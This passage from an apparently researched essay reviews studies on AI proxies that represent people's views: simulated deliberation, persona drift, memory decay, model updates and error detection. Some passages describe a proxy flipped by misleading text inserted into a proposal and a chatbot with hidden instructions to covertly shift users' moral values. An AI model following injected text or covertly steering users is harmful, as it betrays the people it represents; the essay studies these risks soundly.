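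The panel's steady percentage also leaves out the undecided, who fell from 35.8% of the panel to 3.3%. Counting everyone, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting rose from about 28% to 39%. Undecided people have the most to gain from a proxy that can simulate deliberation, and a prediction of "no change" gives them no vote.

Telling agents their respondent's real first answer brought the final results closer to the panel's, but mostly because agents adopted whichever side the prompt gave them. Jang and colleagues also showed agents an argument against their current position and varied only who had supposedly made it. GPT-6-sol's agents switched sides 93% of the time when the argument appeared as their own last statement, 34% when it came from an expert, and 18% when it came from another participant. People in a discussion probably don't treat each other's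 arguments that way.

The models all knew the poll's real outcome, but hiding the reactors' names didn't make the simulations noticeably more accurate.

A proxy based on a two-hour interview might do better than these agents, which had five facts about each person. The models ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off, and two short summaries are a poor substitute for a three-day session with experts and moderators. The study compares only group totals because the organisers never released individual answers from the later surveys. A richer record of each person would probably help most with the agents' starting opinions. Whether it would stop agents from changing sides for reasons unrelated to what anyone else said is less clear.

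### Moving too far, or all to the same place

Wali and Tayyab (2026) found similar problems with different models in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, which used America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 registered American voters. They gave five models each voter's demographic details, asked the poll's questions, showed the models a balanced briefing, and asked the questions again.

The simulations failed most on five questions about supporters of the opposing party. Real participants became slightly less hostile, by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The voters simulated by GPT-5.1 became more hostile, by 0.50 points. Those simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as real participants did. Those simulated by DeepSeek V3 barely changed, and even they were no closer to the human average than a prediction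 of no change.

Wali and Tayyab also replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility then fell by 0.75 points for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than three times the change in people who had deliberated about politics. Like the sealed monologues, this shows that a model's answers can change a lot without any relevant argument.

GPT-5.1 did better on policy questions, moving in the opposite direction from people on 12 of 47, compared with 4 of the 5 questions about opponents. The policy questions are more relevant to a proxy that votes on ballot measures. Wali and Tayyab acknowledge that the comparison is weakened because the people had moderated discussions and heard from experts, while the models mostly just read. When they added statements from other agents, GPT-5.1 improved, but Gemini's overshoot grew from 6.5 to 18 times the human change.

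Groups of agents also tend to agree too much. *DEBATE* (2025) compared human groups of four with simulated ones. In 20 groups that human annotators checked, disagreement between people's private opinions fell by 0.11, while disagreement between agents running on Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, fell by 0.33. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) found in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* that agents that exchanged messages usually reached a consensus, and that their final opinions depended much more on the topic and the model's biases than on their starting opinions.

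One explanation is conformity. According to *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), earlier research found that agents often adopt the majority's opinion and may give up correct answers when others disagree. But Jang and colleagues' agents discounted what other participants said and still converged. Even groups that began unanimously on opposite sides ended close together on six of seven questions. The agents were all copies of one model, so they could drift to the same side without influencing each other. If a town's proxies all ran on one model and deliberated before voting, their agreement would be poor evidence that the residents would have agreed.

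### When people do the reflecting

An AI can also help the resident think and leave the conclusion to them. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each participant read a neutral summary of one policy, such as letting police use live facial recognition in public, and rated their agreement with it on a seven-point scale. They rated it again after spending seven minutes on one of three activities, and a third time after a text discussion with their group.

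Some participants talked to a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming, and how someone on the other side might reason. Its instructions were to stay neutral and not press anyone to change their mind. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

| Activity | Changed their rating during the activity | Average change during the activity | Average change by the end |
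| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-guided reflection | 30.1% | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Written reflection | 23.0% | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Unrelated video | 17.4% | 0.24 | 0.79 |

People who talked to the chatbot reconsidered more before the discussion and less during it. By the end, opinions in every condition had changed by about the same total amount and in about the same direction. If Li and colleagues had surveyed people only at the beginning and end, they would have missed the chatbot's effect on opinions.

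In the chatbot group, the average change was also 0.42 points during reflection and 0.55 during discussion, but only 0.73 overall, so some people must have moved one way during reflection and then back during discussion. A proxy that treated the resident's view after seven minutes of reflection as their considered judgement could be recording a view that discussion would change.

The experiment also shows that individuals' opinions can change much more than the average opinion. On facial recognition and on work requirements for Medicaid, average opinion shifted by about a third of a point towards opposition, and on funding for public broadcasting it hardly shifted. But across the three policies, individuals moved by an average of about three quarters of a point in one direction or the other, so many must have moved against the trend or much further than it.

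The people who reflected alone in writing moved towards slightly more extreme positions than those who watched the video, and only 7.4% of them switched between supporting, opposing and being neutral. Jang and colleagues' agents switched sides in about 40% of their monologues. The tasks differed too much for a precise comparison, but the gap is another reason to doubt that a model arguing with itself resembles a person thinking something over.

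The chatbot was neutral because it was instructed to be, and a user could not easily have verified its neutrality. The chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also asked people for their reasons, summarised the discussion and posed open questions, but it had hidden instructions to move their moral ratings in a given direction without openly asking them to change. Either conversation could feel like reflection to the user.

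### Talking to a simulated future self

Some decisions depend on what the person will think many years later. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025), 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 each described a choice they were facing, such as law school or medical school. Most then talked for seven to ten minutes with an animated version of themselves that had supposedly taken one of the two paths. It was aged by 30 years and spoke in a copy of their voice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the older self's memories from a questionnaire about the participant's life and goals. A control group thought about the decision as they normally would.

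The researchers recorded which option people leaned towards before and after. Of those who met a future self from each path, 34% changed their choice, compared with 11% of the control group. People who met only one future self moved towards its path at least about twice as often as the control group, but this could be chance, as each condition had fewer than 40 people. A further group also met a future self who had taken a path generated by the system, such as becoming a professor of bioengineering instead of a doctor or an engineer. Eight of those 40 people chose the new path, while one person in the control group moved to an option outside their original two.

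This shows that a simulated future self can influence a choice, and perhaps suggest a good option that the person had missed, but not that the simulation correctly predicted how the person's life would go or what they would come to value. The researchers designed every future self to describe a good outcome, so a participant could hear from a contented lawyer and then from a contented doctor. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe the avatars as "simulations, not prophecies". Nobody could check an avatar's predictions for 30 years, and even then only for the path the person had taken.

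Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?* adds that it isn't clear whether decisions made in the moment will last, and that the worldviews of an avatar's creators influence its advice. A resident might well change their vote after meeting a cheerful future self who lives beside the data centre, but the avatar's creators could just as easily have written a future self who missed the river.

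### The order of the arguments

The resident's conclusion could also depend on the order in which they hear the evidence. Suppose their support for the data centre starts at 50 out of 100. An economist's testimony moves it halfway to 100, and an ecologist's moves it halfway to 0. If the economist speaks first, the resident's support goes from 50 to 75 and then to 37.5, and they vote no. If the ecologist speaks first, it goes from 50 to 25 and then to 62.5, and they vote yes.

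More generally, if each witness moves the resident a fraction *k* of the remaining distance, the resident's final positions under the two orders differ by 100*k*² points. That is 25 points when *k* is one half and one point when *k* is a tenth. Order would make no difference if each witness added or subtracted a fixed amount. In this example the last witness has the advantage, but the first would have it with someone who judges everything in light of what they heard first.

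The evidence on how much order matters to real people is mixed. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cites research in which people's moral judgements changed with the order of the scenarios. But *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) found no detectable difference in any of 25 scenarios between people who answered reflective questions before giving their judgement and those who answered them afterwards. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), people read a model's counterarguments on two moral dilemmas, and the order of the dilemmas did not systematically affect how far they revised their judgements. These results are about the order of questions, though, and a weekend of hearings has many more points at which order could matter.

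If order does matter, the resident could reach any of several considered judgements after a fair hearing. (Yudkowsky's proposal for extrapolated volition faces a similar problem, which he called spread.) A proxy that simulates one hearing and votes on the result hides the other judgements. It could instead simulate twenty hearings in different orders. If nineteen ended in a no, the order would hardly matter, but if only twelve did, the resident should know that before the proxy votes.

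Even that spread would partly reflect the model's own biases. Language models are biased by an option's position in a list, and they react very differently to an argument depending on who it is attributed to. Researchers usually handle order by varying it, as Jang and colleagues did when they showed half the agents the case for resuming first. This balances out the effect in a group total, but each person can hear the arguments for the first time only once, in one order, so no experiment can directly measure an individual resident's range.

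The simulated hearings might still be useful for the arguments they produce. Jang and colleagues consider this a more promising use of simulated deliberation than predicting opinion, although they could not test how well the arguments reflect real people's views. A proxy could show the resident the points from both sides that most often changed the simulated result, then ask how they want to vote.

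## How a proxy's values and the person's come apart over time

A proxy that votes as the resident would this year may no longer do so in five years, because either of them may change, and each may change the other.

Suppose the resident's support for data centres is 45 out of 100, and the proxy estimates it at 55. If a score above 50 means a yes vote, the proxy already votes yes where the resident would vote no. The table shows some ways the gap between the two scores could change over time.

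| What happened | Resident | Proxy's estimate | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 45 | 55 | 10 |
| The proxy moved | 45 | 75 | 30 |
| The resident moved | 25 | 55 | 30 |
| Both moved | 35 | 65 | 30 |
| The resident corrected the proxy | 45 | 47 | 2 |
| The proxy influenced the resident | 53 | 55 | 2 |

We can't tell from a gap of 30 between the proxy and the resident which of them changed. Even a gap of 2 doesn't mean the proxy has improved, because the resident may have moved towards it. If the resident corrected the proxy, it now votes no, as the resident would. If the proxy influenced the resident, both now vote yes because the resident has come to agree with the proxy's mistake.

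### Fading back to the default

Developers usually describe the person at the start of a conversation, and that description becomes a shrinking share of the text the model reads as the conversation continues. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens over more than 100 rounds of dialogue. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000, and answered the same test questions at ten points in each dialogue.

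The models' answers became less like the character's and more like the answers the same models gave with no character to play. The dialogues were well within the length the models could handle, so the models still had access to the character description. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing text weakens the description's effect.

Characters faded faster when users asked for practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, than when users interviewed them about themselves. A proxy's work on a long ballot is closer to practical help. Characters faded less in larger models, but they faded even in the largest. A proxy could lose a resident's tone of voice and still vote correctly, but the characters' scores on a personality test also moved towards the model's default, so the change was not only in style.

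Fading can begin much sooner. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which an older model, LLaMA-2-70B, drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that models drift from their usual assistant character most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy, and hardly at all when writing code. A conversation about a resident's values is probably closer to philosophy than to coding.

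### Wrong from the first conversation

A proxy can also be stable but wrong. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, built 1,238 agents from respondents to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. Each agent had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival (putting economic and physical security first) to self-expression. The agents discussed subjects such as unemployment benefits and water limits for farmers, and another language model judged which values they expressed.

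| Model | Agents that expressed their assigned values at the start | Agents that drifted later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

The drift figures are probably too low, because they compare an agent's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two, and the average agent had only about six conversations. Atif and colleagues also treat all the percentages as approximate, because judging values from dialogue is subjective. Even so, more than half the agents misrepresented their person before drift had much chance to begin, so a low drift rate does not show that a proxy represents its person accurately.

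The share of agents with moderate positions on both scales fell from 19.8% at the start to between 6.6% and 13.0% by the end, depending on the model. Agents instructed to be persuasive had three to five times the odds of misrepresenting their values. This is worrying for a proxy that argues on a resident's behalf in a public deliberation, because its role includes persuading others.

When the researchers removed demographic details and gave 82 agents only their values, the share that expressed those values at the start rose to 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini. The models may earlier have been following stereotypes about age or country instead of the values they were given. But the researchers chose these 82 agents to cover all value combinations evenly, so the group probably contained fewer moderates, which may explain some of the improvement.

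### Training a proxy to stay consistent

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues tried to reduce drift through training. Their models played students, therapy patients and conversation partners. One known failure of simulated patients is that they recover from depression after a few kind words.

The researchers measured three kinds of consistency, with another language model as the judge:

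- whether each line fits the description in the prompt
- whether it contradicts an earlier line
- whether the conversation so far implies the same answers to questions about the character as the description does

A small Gemma model playing students scored 0.93 out of 1 for avoiding contradictions but only 0.51 for fitting the description of the student it was playing. A proxy with similar scores would sound coherent but represent the person poorly.

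The researchers then used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces conversations, receives a reward for each line that fits the description, and adjusts its internal numbers to increase that reward. After training, Llama-3.1-8B's score for fitting the description was 58.5% higher in open conversation, 37.6% higher when it played a patient and 20.6% higher when it played a student, and it stayed high in longer dialogues. The reward used the same measure as this test, so the model may partly have learned what the judge scores highly, but human raters also saw an improvement.

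Ordinary fine-tuning may also help. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated civic meetings and measured how recognisable each speaker was. Recognisability changed by an average of 0.128 between the early and late turns with prompts alone, and by 0.080 after fine-tuning.

But this kind of training makes a proxy consistent with a description of the person that may be out of date. If the resident has turned against data centres since the interview, the reward would favour a proxy that still supports them. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes of view.

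### What happens to the notes

A proxy that serves someone for years can't reread every conversation before each vote, so it keeps notes and condenses them. Each time it does, it can lose detail. "Would rather keep the swimming spot, if the jobs can go elsewhere" might become "wants to protect the river", then "opposes building near the river". *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a mild preference that grows stronger with each rewrite until the system acts against what the user wanted.

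*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles that it could solve without notes. The model wrote general lessons from the correct solutions and revised them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about 53% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the repeated rewriting must have caused the drop.

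This happened partly because rewriting removed the conditions under which a lesson applied, much as the resident's notes lost the condition about jobs. Stronger models had the problem too. When GPT-5.5 managed its own notes on a related set of puzzles, its accuracy rose from 78% to 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps.

Puzzles have correct answers, so these figures don't show how quickly notes on someone's values would deteriorate. But Zhang and colleagues also found that keeping the original records worked about as well as the summaries they tested, which is a good reason for a proxy to keep the resident's own words.

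But original records can also mislead. In *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), an agent ordered food for a simulated user whose tastes changed. A search of the old records could bring up her love of spicy food, which she had since given up, while an updated summary had it crossed out. The agent did better with the summary across her 20 tasks, though this was only one user. A proxy could get the benefits of both by keeping dated originals alongside a current summary.

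Notes can also fill up with guesses. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 people, most of them invented, and asked the models to do things like suggest a birthday present or describe the person's flat. Between 35% and 49% of the models' claims about these people went beyond the evidence.

In a follow-up over eight rounds, most of the models added roughly 5 to 15 guesses to their notes each round. The five that accumulated guesses fastest removed at most 5% of their earlier ones. The follow-up covered only two people, and the models had instructions to preserve what they had noted. Still, once a guess is in the notes, a later version of the proxy may treat it as something the resident said.

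Even accurate notes can cause mistakes. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, found that preferences in memory, such as being careful with money, affected decisions to which they did not apply. This made decisions worse 38% to 83% of the time, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral notes. The researchers refined their scenarios to provoke the fault, so it is probably less common in ordinary use. But as a proxy learns more about its owner, it has more irrelevant facts to ignore.

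### The same record with a new model

The record can stay the same while the model that reads it changes. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that companies often update a model without renaming it and may withdraw the older versions. A resident could therefore have a different proxy without knowing it.

*Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) found that successive versions of one model could give noticeably different opinions in response to the same prompt. Without regular polls of real people, it is hard to tell whether such a change reflects a shift in public opinion or a change in the model.

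Updating a model doesn't always make it more accurate. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) compared three successive Llama releases of the same size on 14 pairs of survey items. The older two each got the direction of the result right for 13 pairs, and the newest for 10. A difference of three pairs could easily be due to chance, but it is still a reason to test each new version before relying on it.

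Results from the two-hour interviews are more reassuring. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), the current version of that study, reused the same prompt and interviews with 50 participants and changed only the model. Accuracy rose by five percentage points over two generations of OpenAI models. The best OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, matched 70% of people's answers, the same as Claude Opus 5.5.

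Two models with the same accuracy can cast very different votes. Suppose each votes correctly on 70 of 100 yes-or-no measures. They agree on everything if they make the same 30 mistakes, disagree on about 42 measures if their mistakes are independent, and disagree on 60 if they have no mistakes in common. An update could therefore change dozens of a resident's votes without changing the proxy's accuracy.

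### Outside pressure on the proxy

In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, the political scientist Andrew Hall describes building a proxy to advise him on shareholder votes. He worked with Claude to write down his views on how companies should be run, then gave the proxy a deliberately difficult proposal, which asked Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The proxy recommended voting no, for reasons he recognised as his own. After he added misleading text to the proposal, it recommended voting yes, although neither his views nor its record of them had changed.

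Hall also built a separate system to imitate ISS, one of the two dominant firms that advise investors how to vote. With carefully written instructions, it agreed with ISS on more than 90% of 35 real proposals. But small changes in the instructions, such as emphasising "long-term shareholder value" rather than "stakeholder accountability", noticeably changed the agreement rate. A developer who tidied up a proxy's instructions could therefore alter its votes without meaning to.

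The ISS system was harder to sway than a model without such instructions, but Hall still reversed one recommendation by adding claims about what major investors supported. The trials were informal, and the model may have seen ISS's positions in its training text, which would make 90% easier to reach.

Hall expects campaigners to start testing the wording of ballot measures on the major models, much as websites adjust their text for search engines. If they do, proxies could become less faithful each year even if neither the proxies nor the residents' views change.

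Pressure can also come from whoever the proxy is talking to. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) had a model promote one value over ten turns while a simulated user promoted either the same value or its opposite. The opposing pairs were independence versus security and concern for others versus personal power. The researchers tracked the model's position with a formula that estimates values from its internal activity.

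Without instructions, all three models tested leaned towards independence and concern for others. When the model and the user promoted opposite values, the side that matched this default usually won. Instructions that worked at first often lost their effect, or even had the opposite effect, within ten turns. With ordinary written instructions, the two Llama models moved back towards independence even when both they and the user were supposed to promote security.

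If the same happens with proxies, a resident who puts security first would get weaker representation in a long negotiation than a resident whose values match the default. The evidence is indirect, because Liscio and colleagues tested fairly old open models and measured their internal activity, not their votes.

### When the resident changes

How quickly a record goes out of date depends on what it contains. People's broad values seem to change slowly. Atif and colleagues cite long-term studies by Bardi and colleagues (2009) and Vecchione and colleagues (2026) that found them fairly stable. Opinions on particular issues can change much faster. If the Change Research polls are comparable, at least 29% of voters stopped supporting data centres within 13 months. The true number could be higher, because voters who started supporting them would offset some of the losses.

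These two findings are compatible. A resident who always gave the river twice the weight of jobs might support a data centre until they learn how much water it uses, and then change their vote without changing their values. A proxy should therefore record what the resident values separately from what they believe about each project, and date both, since the beliefs will probably need updating more often.

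Working out how often to renew a person's record would take a panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly over several years. The right interval probably varies from person to person, as the stability of people's choices did in the kidney study.

An old record may lead a proxy to keep a resident's former opinion despite newer evidence in its notes, much as the twins that Ye and colleagues tested stuck to the past ratings in their prompts. A resident who leaves every vote to the proxy may also stop reading about the issues and give it little new evidence to learn from.

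### When the resident follows the proxy

A proxy that explains its votes may also change the mind of the resident it represents. Suppose it says, "You support this because the town needs jobs." The resident, who has never thought much about the measure, finds the reason sensible and agrees. They may have discovered a view they already held or adopted the proxy's guess.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, call the wider risk "implicit value transmission". People who treat a model's output as neutral information may take on values that came from its training. They cite controlled trials in which language models changed people's stated positions at least as effectively as humans did. But they acknowledge that nobody knows how often people hand decisions over to AI, and they find almost no systematic research on how repeated delegation affects people's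 ability to think for themselves.

Experiments with chatbots and early proxies give some indirect evidence that a proxy can influence a person's values. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports this effect with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to cause it. An ordinary proxy has no such instructions, so its influence may be weaker, but a resident may be less guarded with a system that claims to report their own views. The nine reversals in the ACPAgent workshops may also show this influence, if participants were deferring to the system.

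Small effects could add up over many votes. Suppose the resident starts at 45, the proxy's estimate stays at 55, and each explanation moves the resident a third of the way towards it. After one explanation the resident is at about 48, and after two at just under 51, which changes their vote to a yes. After four, they are at 53, as in the last row of the table. In general, if each explanation closes a fraction *k* of the gap, a gap of *g* shrinks to *g*(1 − *k*)ⁿ after *n* explanations. The proxy would appear to be getting more accurate because the resident had moved towards its estimate.

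Not all influence of this kind is bad. If the proxy tells the resident something true and relevant, and they change their mind because of it, their new view may be a considered judgement. The problem arises when the resident agrees because they assume the proxy already knows what they think. The proxy will then record their agreement in its notes as new evidence that it was right.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno describe a similar loop on a larger scale, in which models influence people's behaviour and developers then train new models on that behaviour. Filtering out text written by AI would not solve this, because the people themselves have changed. A personal proxy has the same problem with its records. The only answers it can't have influenced are the ones the resident gave before using it, which are the most out of date.

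## Finding and correcting a proxy's errors

A resident who never looks at a proxy's votes won't learn that one was wrong, and the proxy's own notes may contain the same mistake. To find errors, somebody has to compare the proxy's decisions with something else, such as the resident's own choices, the proxy's answers from last year, or the answers of the same model without the record. A proxy can do well on one comparison and badly on another.

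### Decisions the person has already made

The most direct check is to hide some of a person's decisions from the proxy, have it predict them, and count the mistakes. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) did this with a long-running survey of Dutch households. The researchers built a proxy of each person from their answers before 2023 and tested it on their later answers. The proxies did better on yes-or-no questions and others with few possible answers than on subjective questions.

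Hiding a resident's latest decisions and asking a proxy to predict them is closer to how people would use a proxy than hiding random ones. If a random vote on a quarry is hidden, another vote on the same quarry may still be in the record and reveal the answer. But when the proxy gets a later decision wrong, this test doesn't show whether it misread the resident or the resident has since changed.

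Past decisions also cover only subjects that have already come up. To test the proxy on a new subject, the resident has to decide before seeing its answer, because the answer could change the decision. In the ACPAgent workshops, participants reversed nine of their choices after reading the system's recommendation.

If the errors mostly go in one direction, they are easy to reduce. A proxy that overestimates the resident's support for new buildings by 10 points on average can subtract 10. But Wang and colleagues point out that this correction can't supply information about individuals that the predictions lack. In one experiment, they tested how the framing of options changes people's choices. The average effect was 0.94 standard deviations for digital twins and 0.76 for people, which is fairly close. Yet the correlation between how far each twin departed from the average and how far its owner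 did was 0.003. Across 12 such experiments, the median correlation was 0.028.

### Asking the same questions again

To find out whether the resident or the proxy has changed, someone can ask both the same questions every year or two and compare each one's new and earlier answers. Suppose both answer 40 yes-or-no questions at the start, two weeks later and two years later.

| | Answers changed after two weeks | Answers changed after two years |
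| --- | --- | --- |
| Resident | 4 | 5 |
| Proxy | 1 | 12 |

The resident's answers changed about as much in two weeks as in two years, so there is little sign that their views shifted. The proxy's answers changed much more. Without the two-week repeat, the resident's five changes might have looked like a change of mind.

The proxy needs the two-week repeat too, because models can give different answers by chance. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) examined common ways to make simulated people less stereotyped, such as adding backstories or making the model's word choice more random. With one model, these methods made simulated people's answers vary about twice as much as real people's answers did over ten days.

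The resident's answers to the list have to stay out of the proxy's notes, or the proxy could look them up. The list also doesn't show why the resident's answers changed. If they moved towards the proxy's, the proxy may have persuaded the resident. Including subjects that the proxy never discusses with the resident could help test this. If the resident's answers moved towards the proxy's only on the subjects they had discussed, the proxy's influence would be a likely cause. But a fixed list can't include questions that nobody has thought of yet, where extrapolation errors are most likely.

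### Taking the record away

Running the same model without the resident's record shows how it would vote by default. These default choices can often match people's preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested models that choose which of two replies a particular user would prefer. They were right 70% to 75% of the time with no information about the user, because these users wanted some things that most people want, such as a clear structure.

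Suppose a proxy votes correctly on 77 of 100 measures and the model default is right on 75. If the two differ on 20 measures, exactly one of them is right each time, so the proxy must be right on 11 and the default on 9. The record therefore changed 20 votes, but only 11 of the changes were improvements.

The record can also change a vote because of a stereotype. A developer can check for this by testing a version of the proxy that has only the resident's demographic details. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites an analysis of digital twins from the Twin-2K-500 dataset, whose accuracy was 0.765 with demographic details and 0.757 with 500 of the person's own answers. A few profile details also predicted the twins' answers better than they predicted the real people's, so the twins were probably following the profile too closely. Giving the proxy another person's record, as in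 the shuffling test, would show whether it uses anything specific to the resident.

These comparisons can't show whether the proxy got any single vote wrong. If the default, the demographic version and the full proxy all vote no on the data centre, the resident may also want to vote no.

### Rewording the question and comparing several proxies

A proxy's vote should not change when a prompt is reworded but keeps the same meaning. According to *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026), however, simulated people's answers vary systematically between prompts that mean the same thing.

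Asking the same question again may not reveal this problem. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 nearly always gave the same verdict when they received the same moral scenario again. But it estimated that altering the scenario would change the verdict 15% to 25% of the time even where a model's verdicts barely varied, and 35% to 55% of the time where they already varied a good deal.

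If the proxy votes yes on three neutral wordings of the data-centre measure and no on two others, the record probably gives it no firm basis for either vote, and the proxy should ask the resident. Five matching votes could still be wrong, because the proxy may misread the resident in the same way each time.

A developer can also build several proxies from the same record. If the record contains only the warehouse and quarry votes, the proxies might give the river different weights, which would show that the record doesn't settle the data-centre vote.

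However, copies of one model may all make the same wrong guess. Across 12 combinations of models and tests, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that agreement among a model's repeated answers was only weakly related to whether the most common answer was correct. In one comparison, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the most common answer was still wrong 48% of the time. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions and generated three extra answers to each. The first model made nine errors, and in four of them all three extra answers supported the original answer. The same happened in two of the second model's eight errors.

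Using different models should remove some of these shared errors, but not all. In the rerun of the Korean poll on nuclear reactors, all six models ended with the wrong majority.

### Whether models can tell when they are guessing

Low and Duys describe the technical part of the problem as teaching an agent to tell when it has a real basis to speak for someone and when it is guessing. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) was an early test of one simple approach, which is to have the model estimate its own certainty. The hope is that the model will be less certain when the description of a person leaves too much out.

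A model's confidence can help identify its errors to some extent when it infers broad facts about a person. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) had models infer people's political side from debate arguments and Reddit comments. GPT-4o's accuracy score was around 0.5 out of 1, which is close to guessing, for the texts where it reported the least confidence, and above 0.8 for those where it reported the most. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) found that models inferring demographic details from people's behaviour were usually more accurate when they were more confident.

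The evidence is less encouraging for individual preferences. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) tested a model that predicts people's preferences, including on PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. The model was well *calibrated* there, meaning that predictions it made with 60% probability were right about 60% of the time. Its probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of only 2.7 percentage points. But its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, was 0.224, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. A calibrated model with that score typically gives probabilities of roughly 34% or 66%. A proxy like this would express its uncertainty accurately, but it would have to return most votes to the resident.

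How well stated confidence predicts correctness on factual questions varies between studies. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 95% of the time. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), which used questions that models often get wrong, the figure was only 58% for GPT-4o and 52% for Gemma 4 31B. Confidence was much better at predicting whether those models would answer. Small changes to the procedure also affect stated confidence. When Meyer and colleagues asked for confidence in the same answers with an equivalent prompt, 4% to 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8 in one direction or the other.

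*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) suggests why a model's confidence may mislead a resident. In all but one comparison, the average confidence of 20 models was a better predictor of whether a particular model would be right than that model's own confidence. This implies that a model's confidence mostly reflects how difficult the question is for models in general. If the same is true of proxies, high confidence in a yes vote may only mean that most people would vote yes. Lena was far less willing than average to charge companies for river water, so her proxy would then vote confidently against her view.

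### When a proxy should ask

Models tend to answer even when they have little information, unless a developer gives them the option not to. In *KnowledgeGain* (2026), people answering questions about science news chose "I don't know" 24.1% of the time. Simulated readers never chose it until the researchers added it as an option, and then chose it 38.6% of the time.

*AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that leaves many of a person's traits blank when it lacks evidence. The system can also give a set of possible values for a trait. These sets are meant to contain the right value 90% of the time, and in tests they did so 92% to 98% of the time. If a proxy used such sets for votes, it would ask the person whenever a set contained both yes and no. The tests covered only traits, though, and a system could always include the right vote by giving both answers every time.

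A proxy doesn't need to ask about everything it is unsure of. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent should act if one action suits every preference the person might have, and ask if none does. The proxy knows from the warehouse and quarry votes only that the river's weight is between 1/3 and 3 times that of jobs. Suppose a modified data centre scores 4 for jobs and −1 for the river. Its total is positive for any weight in that range, so the proxy can vote yes. The original data centre scored −3 for the river, so its total could be positive or negative, and the proxy should ask.

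This rule works only if the proxy notices what it doesn't know. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 130 errands on a simulated phone, and gave them a history of 3,051 things the phone's fictional owner had done. The history contained some of the details missing from the errand requests, such as the owner's usual restaurant. The agent could get others, such as how many people were coming to dinner, only by asking. The best agent asked for about 44% of the details that only the owner knew.

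Sometimes the agents noticed a gap and guessed. At other times they didn't notice it, as when one booked a trip on whatever dates the app had already filled in. A proxy would make a similar mistake if it took "the river" to mean clean water without considering that the resident might mean a full river.

As one model received more of the owner's history, the share of necessary details it asked for fell from 33.6% to 21.2%. Requiring agents to look for missing details before they started helped. For Claude Sonnet 5, that share rose from 26% to 85%, and the share of errands it completed correctly rose from 39% to 54%. But the share of its questions that were necessary fell from 60% to 43%. The errands had right answers, and a language model played the owner, so these results may not carry over to questions of value.

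Knowing what to ask is also hard. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Is He Extroverted?*, took 300 questions from the scripts of *Friends*, *Frasier* and *The Office*, and had people identify which unknown facts about a character would influence the answer. On average, 59% of the facts one person listed overlapped with another's. A proxy could instead calculate which question would be most informative, but *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that moral preferences may not meet the assumptions these methods rely on.

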